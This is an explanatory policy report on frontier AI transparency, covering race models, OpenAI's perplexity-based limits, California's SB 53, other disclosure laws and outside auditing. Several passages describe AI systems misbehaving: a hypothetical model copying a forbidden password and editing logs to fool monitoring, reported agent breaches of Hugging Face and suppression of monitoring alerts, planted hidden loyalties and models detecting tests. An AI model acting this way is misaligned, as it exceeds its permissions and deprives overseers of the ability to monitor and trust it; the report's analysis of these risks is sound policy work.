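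The group accepts the risk because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. A government might reasonably agree if it could find almost every hidden data centre, but it should prefer tighter security if it doubted that its inspectors could do so.

### What publication is supposed to achieve

The group's main argument is that if a company has to publish the evidence in its safety case, university researchers with no stake in the result can check it. Otherwise, officials who want to know whether a new system is safe have to consult people with access to the evidence, and nearly all of them work for the company that built it. Officials could also show the evidence to rival companies, which would gladly point out a competitor's recklessness but share its interest in avoiding rules for the whole industry.

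The Hugging Face investigation supports this argument because the three outsiders revised their account each time they saw more of OpenAI's records. A hundred groups with the same records would probably have found more and caught each other's errors. Officials would still have to sort good analysis from bad, and they would have much more of both to read.

Publication would also reduce the reward for racing. The group's example is "neuralese", a possible design in which models reason in numbers rather than words. Developers now monitor models' written reasoning, and many researchers would be sorry to lose it. But each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a rival does so first. Under total transparency, every competitor could copy the method as soon as it worked, so the company that developed it would have a model that was harder to monitor and almost no advantage over its rivals.

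Filtered transparency would not have this effect, because a company could still keep its neuralese from competitors. Once it had invested in the method, it would also have a reason to persuade government auditors that the method was harmless. This is a good argument for publishing nearly all research rather than stopping at audits. Even then, companies would still compete through chips, products and secret training data, so some of the incentive to race would remain.

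Publication would also make cheating harder. A company can hide a forbidden training run from a small team of inspectors by studying how they work, but it can't predict what thousands of strangers will look for in its records.

The group is less convincing when it claims that total transparency would practically eliminate hidden loyalties, meaning a model's secret tendency to serve its developer or a government. It argues that anyone could trace such a loyalty through the published training record. But much of the training data would stay secret, which would make it an obvious place to plant a loyalty, and Zingg and colleagues noted that a developer can plant a hidden behaviour with only a few documents. The scheme would still make such loyalties riskier to create and easier to investigate.

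The public could also use the records to judge its regulators. In June, outsiders could not tell whether the order against Fable 5 was a sensible response to danger or a way of punishing Anthropic. If the jailbreak tests and evaluations had been public, courts and members of Congress could have compared the government's reasons with the evidence, and Anthropic could not have exaggerated the strength of its safeguards.

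Kokotajlo and his co-authors concede two drawbacks besides the leaks. Companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests of how often a model misbehaves, because they could no longer keep the results to themselves. This fear is reasonable, given OpenAI's reluctance to announce the incident on the German wiki. They also expect opposition from the leading AI companies, whose methods are their main advantage, and from much of the US executive branch, which would not want to show its research to a rival power.

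The proposal may fail because those opponents would have to sign the treaty or obey it. A sympathetic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *total research transparency would be nice*, calls the idea old and simple and credits the group with working out many of the details. It points out that in the scenario, demand for a deal grows as people become alarmed by models like Mythos and anxious about their jobs. The plan's chances depend on whether this demand grows before one side thinks it has won.

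### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has three main quantities:

- **Capability (*c*)** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A larger *µ* means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.
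- **Safety level (*s*)** runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
- **Enmity (*e*)** is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At an enmity of 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. With no information, teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, each team knows every team's capability. In each case, they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

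Take two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1. With no information, they are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each wins half the time. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*, and each extra win is worth *s*, because it gets nothing from losing. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the half of races that it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/2. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

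*εs* = *ε*/2, so *s* = 1/2

The chance of disaster is therefore also 1/2.

Now suppose the capabilities are public, and the teams have 0.8 and 0.5. The weaker team gets nothing if the stronger one succeeds, so it is willing to give up almost all its precautions to win. With none left, it would score 0.5. The leader has to match that score, so it can keep a safety level of only 0.3, which is equal to its lead. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so the leader's safety is 1/3 on average and the chance of disaster is 2/3.

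Both results match the paper's general formulas. For *n* teams, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*) with no information, if *µ* is less than *en*. With public information, it is 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if *µ* is at most *e*.

With private information, each of the two teams in the example sets its safety at half its own capability. The more capable team wins, with a capability of 2/3 on average, so its safety is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is again 2/3. The paper's formulas give these results for other cases:

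| Chance of disaster | Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 1/2, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Private information | 67% | 83% | 56% | 33% |
| Public information | 67% | 83% | 42% | 42% |

In every column, risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues call this an example of an information hazard. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies now test their models constantly and know a good deal about their own capability, so the useful comparison for them is between private and public information. Neither is safer in every case. Publication makes no difference to the risk in the first two columns, lowers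 it when the teams are less hostile and raises it when skill matters more.

The model is therefore weaker evidence for secrecy than its best-known result suggests. It points to a danger that arises when hostile competitors learn that they are nearly level.

### Sharing methods and enforcing limits

In the model, teams learn each other's capabilities but not each other's methods. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish both. Weaker teams would then catch up, and the leader would lose the advantage that had let it be careful. In the model's public condition, two teams with equal capability both end up taking no precautions. But a company would also have less to fear from losing if it could use the winner's methods the next day, which works like a fall in enmity. The model cannot show which effect is larger, because it assumes that the first team to finish wins and ends the race.

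Teams in the model can also take any risk they like, whereas under the AI 2040 plan governments would limit which systems companies could build. If inspectors could make every team keep a safety level of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster would be at most 10 percent, whatever the teams knew about each other. Publication would help the inspectors find violations, but most of the reduction in risk would come from the limit.

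The order in which governments act therefore matters. If companies published everything first and the treaty then failed, they would be closely matched, fully informed and free to cut corners, which is the most dangerous case in the model. A cautious government would want working inspections before it opened the research.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams build trust by sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. Merging would also leave fewer teams in the race. The researchers acknowledged that secrecy could undermine the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

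### What later research adds

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later applied the same three information conditions to a model of states racing to use a dangerous military technology. It adds the idea of a decisive race, in which even a small lead makes victory much more likely. Such races are usually more dangerous. The paper finds that learning about rivals makes states compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close.

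According to the review of this research in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the competitors in a race are bitter rivals and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. AI may fall under this exception. If the first company to automate its own research would pull far ahead, a few weeks gained by skipping tests could decide the race. Publishing capabilities looks much safer if competitors would catch up within months, as open-weight developers have done so far.

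The same review describes a result by Stafford and Trager that is more like the AI 2040 plan. When one competitor is far enough ahead, it can gain by giving its rival some of its technology in return for leaving the race. The bargain is harder to strike when the two are nearly equal, because the one behind still has a good chance of winning. Stafford and Trager drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power if they agree not to build a bomb. The AI Futures Project would similarly give other countries American research in return for accepting limits.

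Two papers from July 2026 suggest why verification and sharing could help. In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, firms decide how far to push a dangerous technology, and when they doubt that their rivals are rational, they may race to disaster in every equilibrium. Records of a rival testing carefully and stopping when it should would ease some of that doubt. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* used a game of at least five rounds in which players did not know when the race would end. Falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. Shared methods would leave fewer companies far behind, although a laboratory game is only a rough guide to how a company with billions of dollars at stake would behave.

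Bostrom returned to the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, four years after he helped write the race model. He separated two problems that openness affects in opposite ways. The control problem is how to make an advanced AI do what its makers intend. A developer with a comfortable lead can pause development to work on this, but open science and code shrink the lead. The political problem is how to stop a small group from using AI to dominate everyone else. Openness helps with this by making a monopoly less likely.

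He also pointed out that openness would probably speed up AI development, and that how much people value speed may depend on whose interests they count. People alive today could benefit from earlier medical advances, but someone who cares mainly about the long-term future should accept a delay if it makes a catastrophe less likely.

The AI 2040 plan is meant to gain the political benefit of openness without reducing safety. Companies would give up their leads over each other, and the treaty would give all of them the time to be careful that only the leading company has now. If the treaty fails, Bostrom's objection to open science applies fully. He worried less about openness on safety techniques and goals, and companies could publish those without waiting for a treaty.

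### OpenAI publishes a measure of its progress

The perplexity figures that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November 2026 show how capable the company's models had become without revealing how it built them. He gave them as log-perplexity. A language model reads some text and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

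log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token. A lower result means better predictions. OpenAI measured this on internal company code that the models had not seen in training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The last column below converts each figure into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

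| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | Models made large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| 0.76 | A model began to solve long-standing mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | OpenAI expects new abilities but does not know which | 50% to 51% |

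The improvements look small, but Pachocki argues that they bring entirely new abilities, which nobody could have placed on the scale in advance. He recalls answers to old mathematical questions arriving one after another in a single Slack thread, and thinks AI research could change as suddenly. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his warning that AI systems could discover many better training methods in quick succession as soon as 2027. He also expects current ways of checking a model's behaviour to work less well as models get better at detecting tests.

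He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they have reached a safety milestone, such as a replacement for monitoring written reasoning. If the first limit were 0.70, for example, a company whose new model was about to reach it would stop training until it could show that its monitoring worked. Developers would then agree on the next limit and milestone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki proposed neither a number nor a date for the first limit.

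A limit on perplexity would have one clear advantage over a limit on computing power, because perplexity would also reflect improvements in method. A company with a better method could build a much stronger model without exceeding a limit on chips. An employee of METR who posts as Tenobrus noted that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

### Would the limits catch the right models?

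Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses of the measure, quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Laboratories use different data, perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody knows its lowest possible value. It also does not capture what happens after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning, which makes models much more capable without improving their perplexity.

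The last weakness is serious. Zvi Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores in OpenAI's graph, although the company released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and reasoning. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed that progress. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover it, and he has not said what they should be.

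Companies could also get round the limit. OpenAI tests its models on computer code, so a company could train on less code, score worse and still build a model that is dangerous in biology. A cap would tempt companies to understate their scores rather than inflate them, as they are tempted to do in ordinary competition. Outside testers would need to choose the test data and keep it secret.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, gave the most practical reply. He reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are comparable because Microsoft had permission to use the data and splits text into tokens the same way OpenAI does. Other laboratories split text differently, which makes scores harder to compare because longer tokens are harder to predict but there are fewer of them. Suleyman suggested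 measuring the error per byte of text instead, which would largely remove this problem.

Other replies were also mostly friendly. Sam Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought perplexity was a natural basis for limits and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might result from how the company took its measurements, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had little test data. PYMNTS also cites Google DeepMind researchers who say that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

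In the race models' terms, OpenAI and Microsoft have moved towards public information but have not yet agreed on a limit. Microsoft's figure shows that it is well behind OpenAI's best model, which may make both companies less anxious. A rival at 0.75 might have sped up instead. That possibility is a reason to agree on the first limit soon, rather than spend a year collecting scores.

Anthropic had not published its figures when Mowshowitz wrote. In September its chief executive had called on the industry to pace the frontier, so several people asked why the company did not follow OpenAI in publishing them. Nathan Calvin, one of them, argued that the numbers could not be very sensitive commercially if OpenAI was willing to release its own. But Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a legal quiet period until 14 December. Mowshowitz thinks investors could sue over a figure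 missing from its share prospectus, or over any choice the company made in calculating it. The prospectus states that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

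## Laws that require disclosure, and outside auditors

OpenAI and Microsoft chose to publish their perplexity figures, and Anthropic was free to keep its own private. Disclosure laws take away some of these choices. California passed the first American law of this kind for frontier models, and New York, Illinois and the European Union have similar rules. These laws make large developers explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks, but most of the information they require about accidents and unreleased models goes only to officials. They also give outsiders few ways to check what a company has written. Auditors could do that checking.

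Developers had not always kept their voluntary promises. Several had told the Biden White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public models. According to Transformer, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. During those weeks, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested its model for dangerous abilities.

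### What California's SB 53 requires

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He then asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A California Assembly committee described the law's approach as "very light-touch".

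The law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The law applies a simple test of marginal risk by excluding risk from information that people can already get in similar form from other sources.

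| What a large developer must provide | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework, explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk | At all times, with any important change explained within 30 days | The public |
| A report on each new model, with summaries of its risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played | By the day of release | The public |
| A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
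| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | State officials, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |

The company writes its own framework and then has to obey it. A company that promises outside experts will test every model breaks the law if it skips a test, while one that promises to use outside experts "where appropriate" risks very little. The law makes careless promises risky, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

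A company must publish its report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. OpenAI and Anthropic had not released the models that worried their employees in November, so they did not have to publish reports on them. The state should have received summaries of any assessments of those models' catastrophic risks, but it must keep the summaries confidential.

Under SB 53, a developer may black out parts of its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not provide for routine inspection of the full versions.

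A developer may not punish employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

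But these rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. A programmer on another team who discovers a hidden failure would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but might not cover a danger that breaks no law.

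Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's disclosure rules, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't.

### One incident under SB 53

Suppose the company that makes Heron also has a stronger model that only its staff can use. On 1 March 2027, while repairing code overnight, this model copies a password it has no permission to use. It then edits the logs so that the monitoring software shows nothing unusual. An engineer notices this on 3 March.

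Under SB 53, the company makes the first judgement about whether this is a critical safety incident. Nobody is hurt and nobody has stolen the weights, so it can qualify only as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The engineer thinks it shows this, because a model that edits its own logs could hide something much worse. Her manager doesn't think one password comes close to a catastrophe.

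If the company agrees with the engineer, it has until 18 March to send the state a report giving the incident's date, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Officials must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The report is exempt from California's public records law, so journalists can't use that law to obtain it. The public would first hear of the incident ten months later, in the office's next annual summary, due around January 2028. The summary would combine the incident with others and leave out the company's name.

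If the company sides with the manager, the state may never hear about the incident. The engineer can still go to the attorney general if assessing such risks is her job. SB 53 doesn't protect her if she goes to a newspaper. When the company releases the model in June, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, but the law does not specifically require it to list past incidents.

SB 53 also doesn't require the company to tell the password's owner, although data breach laws might. Some of the organisations whose systems OpenAI's agents entered in the summer of 2026 weren't told for weeks or months.

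### How Europe, New York and Illinois compare

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for all general-purpose models and stricter rules for those with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how a company can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the law. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

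New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same as California | Summary of training data, plus summaries of safety documents where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| Disclosure to government | Critical incidents and risks from internal use | Safety incidents | Full safety framework and model reports, serious incidents, and other documents on request |
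| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws because all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

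Europe differs from California most in how much its officials can demand of developers and how heavily they can fine them. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $1 million in California and $600 million in Europe. A company might treat the first as a cost of doing business, but not the second.

European officials are also entitled to see much more than the public is. Even in the jurisdiction with the strongest rules, a citizen who wants to know what went wrong inside a laboratory therefore depends on officials to find out and act. The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use the information.

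### The first year in California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, said at a conference in February that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

That same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required, Fortune reported. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the group had misread an ambiguous passage. Outsiders could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and a report on the model. But the dispute also shows how hard it is to enforce a standard that a company wrote for itself, since the company can say what the standard was meant to require.

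In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for reporting under SB 53. Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. A critical incident under SB 53 generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

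A threshold like this makes sense for sparing companies from reporting every software fault, but much less sense for learning from near misses. An aviation authority that heard only about fatal crashes would miss the engine failures that pilots survived. California's lawmakers wanted to alert the public to serious risks early, but their definition excluded one of the clearest warnings so far.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the breach in September, served a subpoena later that month and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* says he accuses the company of violating consumer protection law and creating a public nuisance, and quotes him as calling the breach "only one of 80 known incidents". He wants a court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 by itself provides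 only for a fine.

California's Attorney General alleges in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public it strictly controlled its experiments while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also objects to what the state received in response to its subpoenas, which a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* describes as "self-serving blog posts", other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has. No court has yet tested either account.

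If the complaint is accurate, a state with subpoena power got little from OpenAI beyond what newspapers reported. SB 53 had given officials no better way to get the records, because it requires summaries and short incident reports rather than access. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this problem in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), writing that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement would depend on press reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

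The suit could also discourage candour. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A legal duty to report reduces this problem because it applies equally to rivals that would rather keep quiet, but SB 53 imposes that duty only for the few incidents it covers.

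By August even OpenAI wanted California to amend SB 53 to expand safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). In November a panel of four experts advised Newsom's administration on next steps. The resulting recommendations, summarised in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, include cutting the reporting deadline to 48 hours, covering more kinds of incident, and protecting contractors and former employees who report dangers. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, which would give the public a rough measure of work that companies now do in private.

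These proposals would need to pass the legislature. The reporting changes would do the most good. With a lower reporting threshold, the office would have received a report on the Hugging Face breach, and it might have noticed that several laboratories were having the same problem.

### What a transparency score measures

The best-known attempt to compare companies' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by a group at Stanford University. Its researchers check whether each developer discloses each of 100 items about how it built its model, what the model can do and how people use it, and they give the developer one point for each item it discloses.

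The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. It fell partly because the researchers changed many indicators and assessed a different set of companies in 2025, but some developers also disclosed less than before.

| Developer | Score out of 100, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
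| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| xAI | 14 |

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had released the weights of leading models, yet each scored below OpenAI, which keeps the weights of its best models secret. IBM scored more than twice as high as Anthropic, but IBM's models were far from the frontier, and it had less to fear from telling competitors how it made them.

A disclosure score measures how much a company reveals, not how safe it is. A company that honestly reported reckless testing would earn the same points as one that honestly reported careful testing. The score also doesn't show whether a company's account is true, because the researchers check only whether it has disclosed something and cannot inspect its servers. Somebody would have to look at the company's records to verify its answers. A buyer can still use the index to find out which questions a company has declined to answer.

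### Showing auditors what the public cannot see

An auditor can examine confidential records and publish a conclusion. Companies already let accountants see their bank statements on this basis, and investors rely on the result without seeing the statements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for AI safety. It defines an audit as an outside party's rigorous check of a developer's claims and practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

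They argue that publication alone cannot create justified trust, because many important details are confidential for good reasons and most readers lack the expertise to interpret them. For example, a description of how a laboratory guards its model weights is useful to an expert who can visit and test the security, but publishing it in full would help a thief more.

The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the second, they get more private information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. At the top level, auditors could rule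 out serious deception by the company.

No current audit offers that kind of certainty. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach could not offer it because OpenAI set the investigation's scope. An audit report should therefore state how much access the auditors had. A finding of no problems is much stronger evidence if the auditors spent months with the whole archive than if they spent two days with selected files.

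Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. If an auditor approves Heron in March and the company connects it to customers' bank accounts in May, the March report no longer describes the product people are using. The paper recommends thorough periodic reviews, new checks after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes quickly.

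The paper suggests a standard audit report that covers the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning. The public would get a summarised or redacted version, while the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full report. The company could correct factual errors but should not be able to change the conclusions. A hospital deciding whether to buy Heron might read in the public version that the auditors had confirmed the claims about medical errors but found patient data less secure than advertised, without learning exactly where the weakness was.

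Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and so could benefit if audits became normal. They do propose a supervisor for the auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees company accountants.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the laboratory. Sam Altman pledged that month that OpenAI would match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors partly carry out that pledge.

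An evaluator embedded in a company can notice a problem while engineers are still arguing about it, instead of reconstructing it months later. But she may be less independent, because she socializes with the people she is judging and the company may decide not to renew the arrangement.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that it also provides for an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts this self-regulation with the laws Newsom was considering the same week. The accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because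 the California law requires a company to explain how it uses outside assessors but does not require it to hire one.

All these arrangements are weaker if the developer chooses the auditor, because a group that publishes a harsh report may lose the next contract to a more lenient one. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. Working without a fee, as METR did on the breach, does not remove this pressure.

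In September Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing, described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. The November recommendations go further. The state would license auditors, could revoke the licence of any that lost their independence, and might assign them to companies. Companies would still pay for the audits, and a surcharge on auditors' fees would fund public computing power.

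If the state assigned auditors, a developer could not shop for a lenient one, but politicians would gain some influence over who inspects a company. California, for instance, is suing one of the companies it would be assigning auditors to. Choosing among licensed auditors by lottery would prevent both the shopping and the political influence. Brundage and colleagues recommend other safeguards, such as standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor.

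A year-long waiting period between jobs would leave fewer qualified people to do the audits, which is a problem in such a small field. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, lists 13 authors. One has since joined Anthropic and another the state office that receives incident reports, and one of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly, but the rule would have made each of them wait a year.

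The recommendations would also require auditors to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would greatly improve on the current system, in which officials can receive a company's own summary with no expert assessment of the evidence behind it.

### The charge of transparency washing

Some critics call disclosure laws "transparency washing", meaning that a company can publish hundreds of pages, look accountable and carry on as before, while politicians claim to have dealt with the problem. SB 53 gives this criticism some support. The Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires and earthquakes, can receive and review a report of a dangerous model, but the law does not let it order the company to stop using the model.

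In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), the academics who advised Newsom, call their approach "trust but verify". They would first require companies to publish information to a common standard, then have outsiders check it. They also recommend protecting employees who speak up and researchers who test models in good faith, and creating a system for reporting harm after release. Existing regulators could use those reports to act under powers they already have, or to identify powers they need but lack.

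On this view, disclosure is useful only if someone can act on it, such as a customer who can buy from another company, a court that can award damages, or an official who can halt a release. The events of 2026 support this. Anthropic stopped hiding its limit on Fable 5 because the researchers who objected were also customers. Bonta could sue over the Hugging Face breach because consumer protection law already allowed it. But no Californian official can order a company to shut down an unreleased model, even if the quarterly summary is alarming.

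The strongest defence of SB 53 is that it produces evidence for better laws. Regulators may lock in bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. *Trust but Verify* calls this an evidence dilemma and presents the law as a way to learn more before choosing. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, also favours disclosure over technical rules or approval before release, because the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour.

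This defence was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because the evidence has started to arrive and much of it came from victims, journalists and voluntary reports rather than through SB 53. The law will have been a sensible first step if California's legislature uses that evidence to lower the reporting threshold and require audits, but the charge of transparency washing will be hard to rebut if the law is still the same in 2028.

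### Cost, trade secrets and help for attackers

Small companies are the least able to afford disclosure, so SB 53 places its heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Most of these already published safety frameworks and system cards, and they can put the required information in their system cards instead of writing separate reports. Audits would cost much more, because they take skilled people months. They could reasonably begin with the few largest developers, which can pay for them and have the most dangerous models.

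The computing-power threshold is a weaker part of the design. Companies can use it to determine in advance whether the law applies to them, but, like any limit on computing power, it doesn't account for improvements in method. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

Companies also complain about following different rules in each state. One federal law would be cheaper to obey, but it could be weaker than California's. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan is revising a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Companies could then follow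 the federal rules in most of the country, but they would still face stricter rules in states that had passed them.

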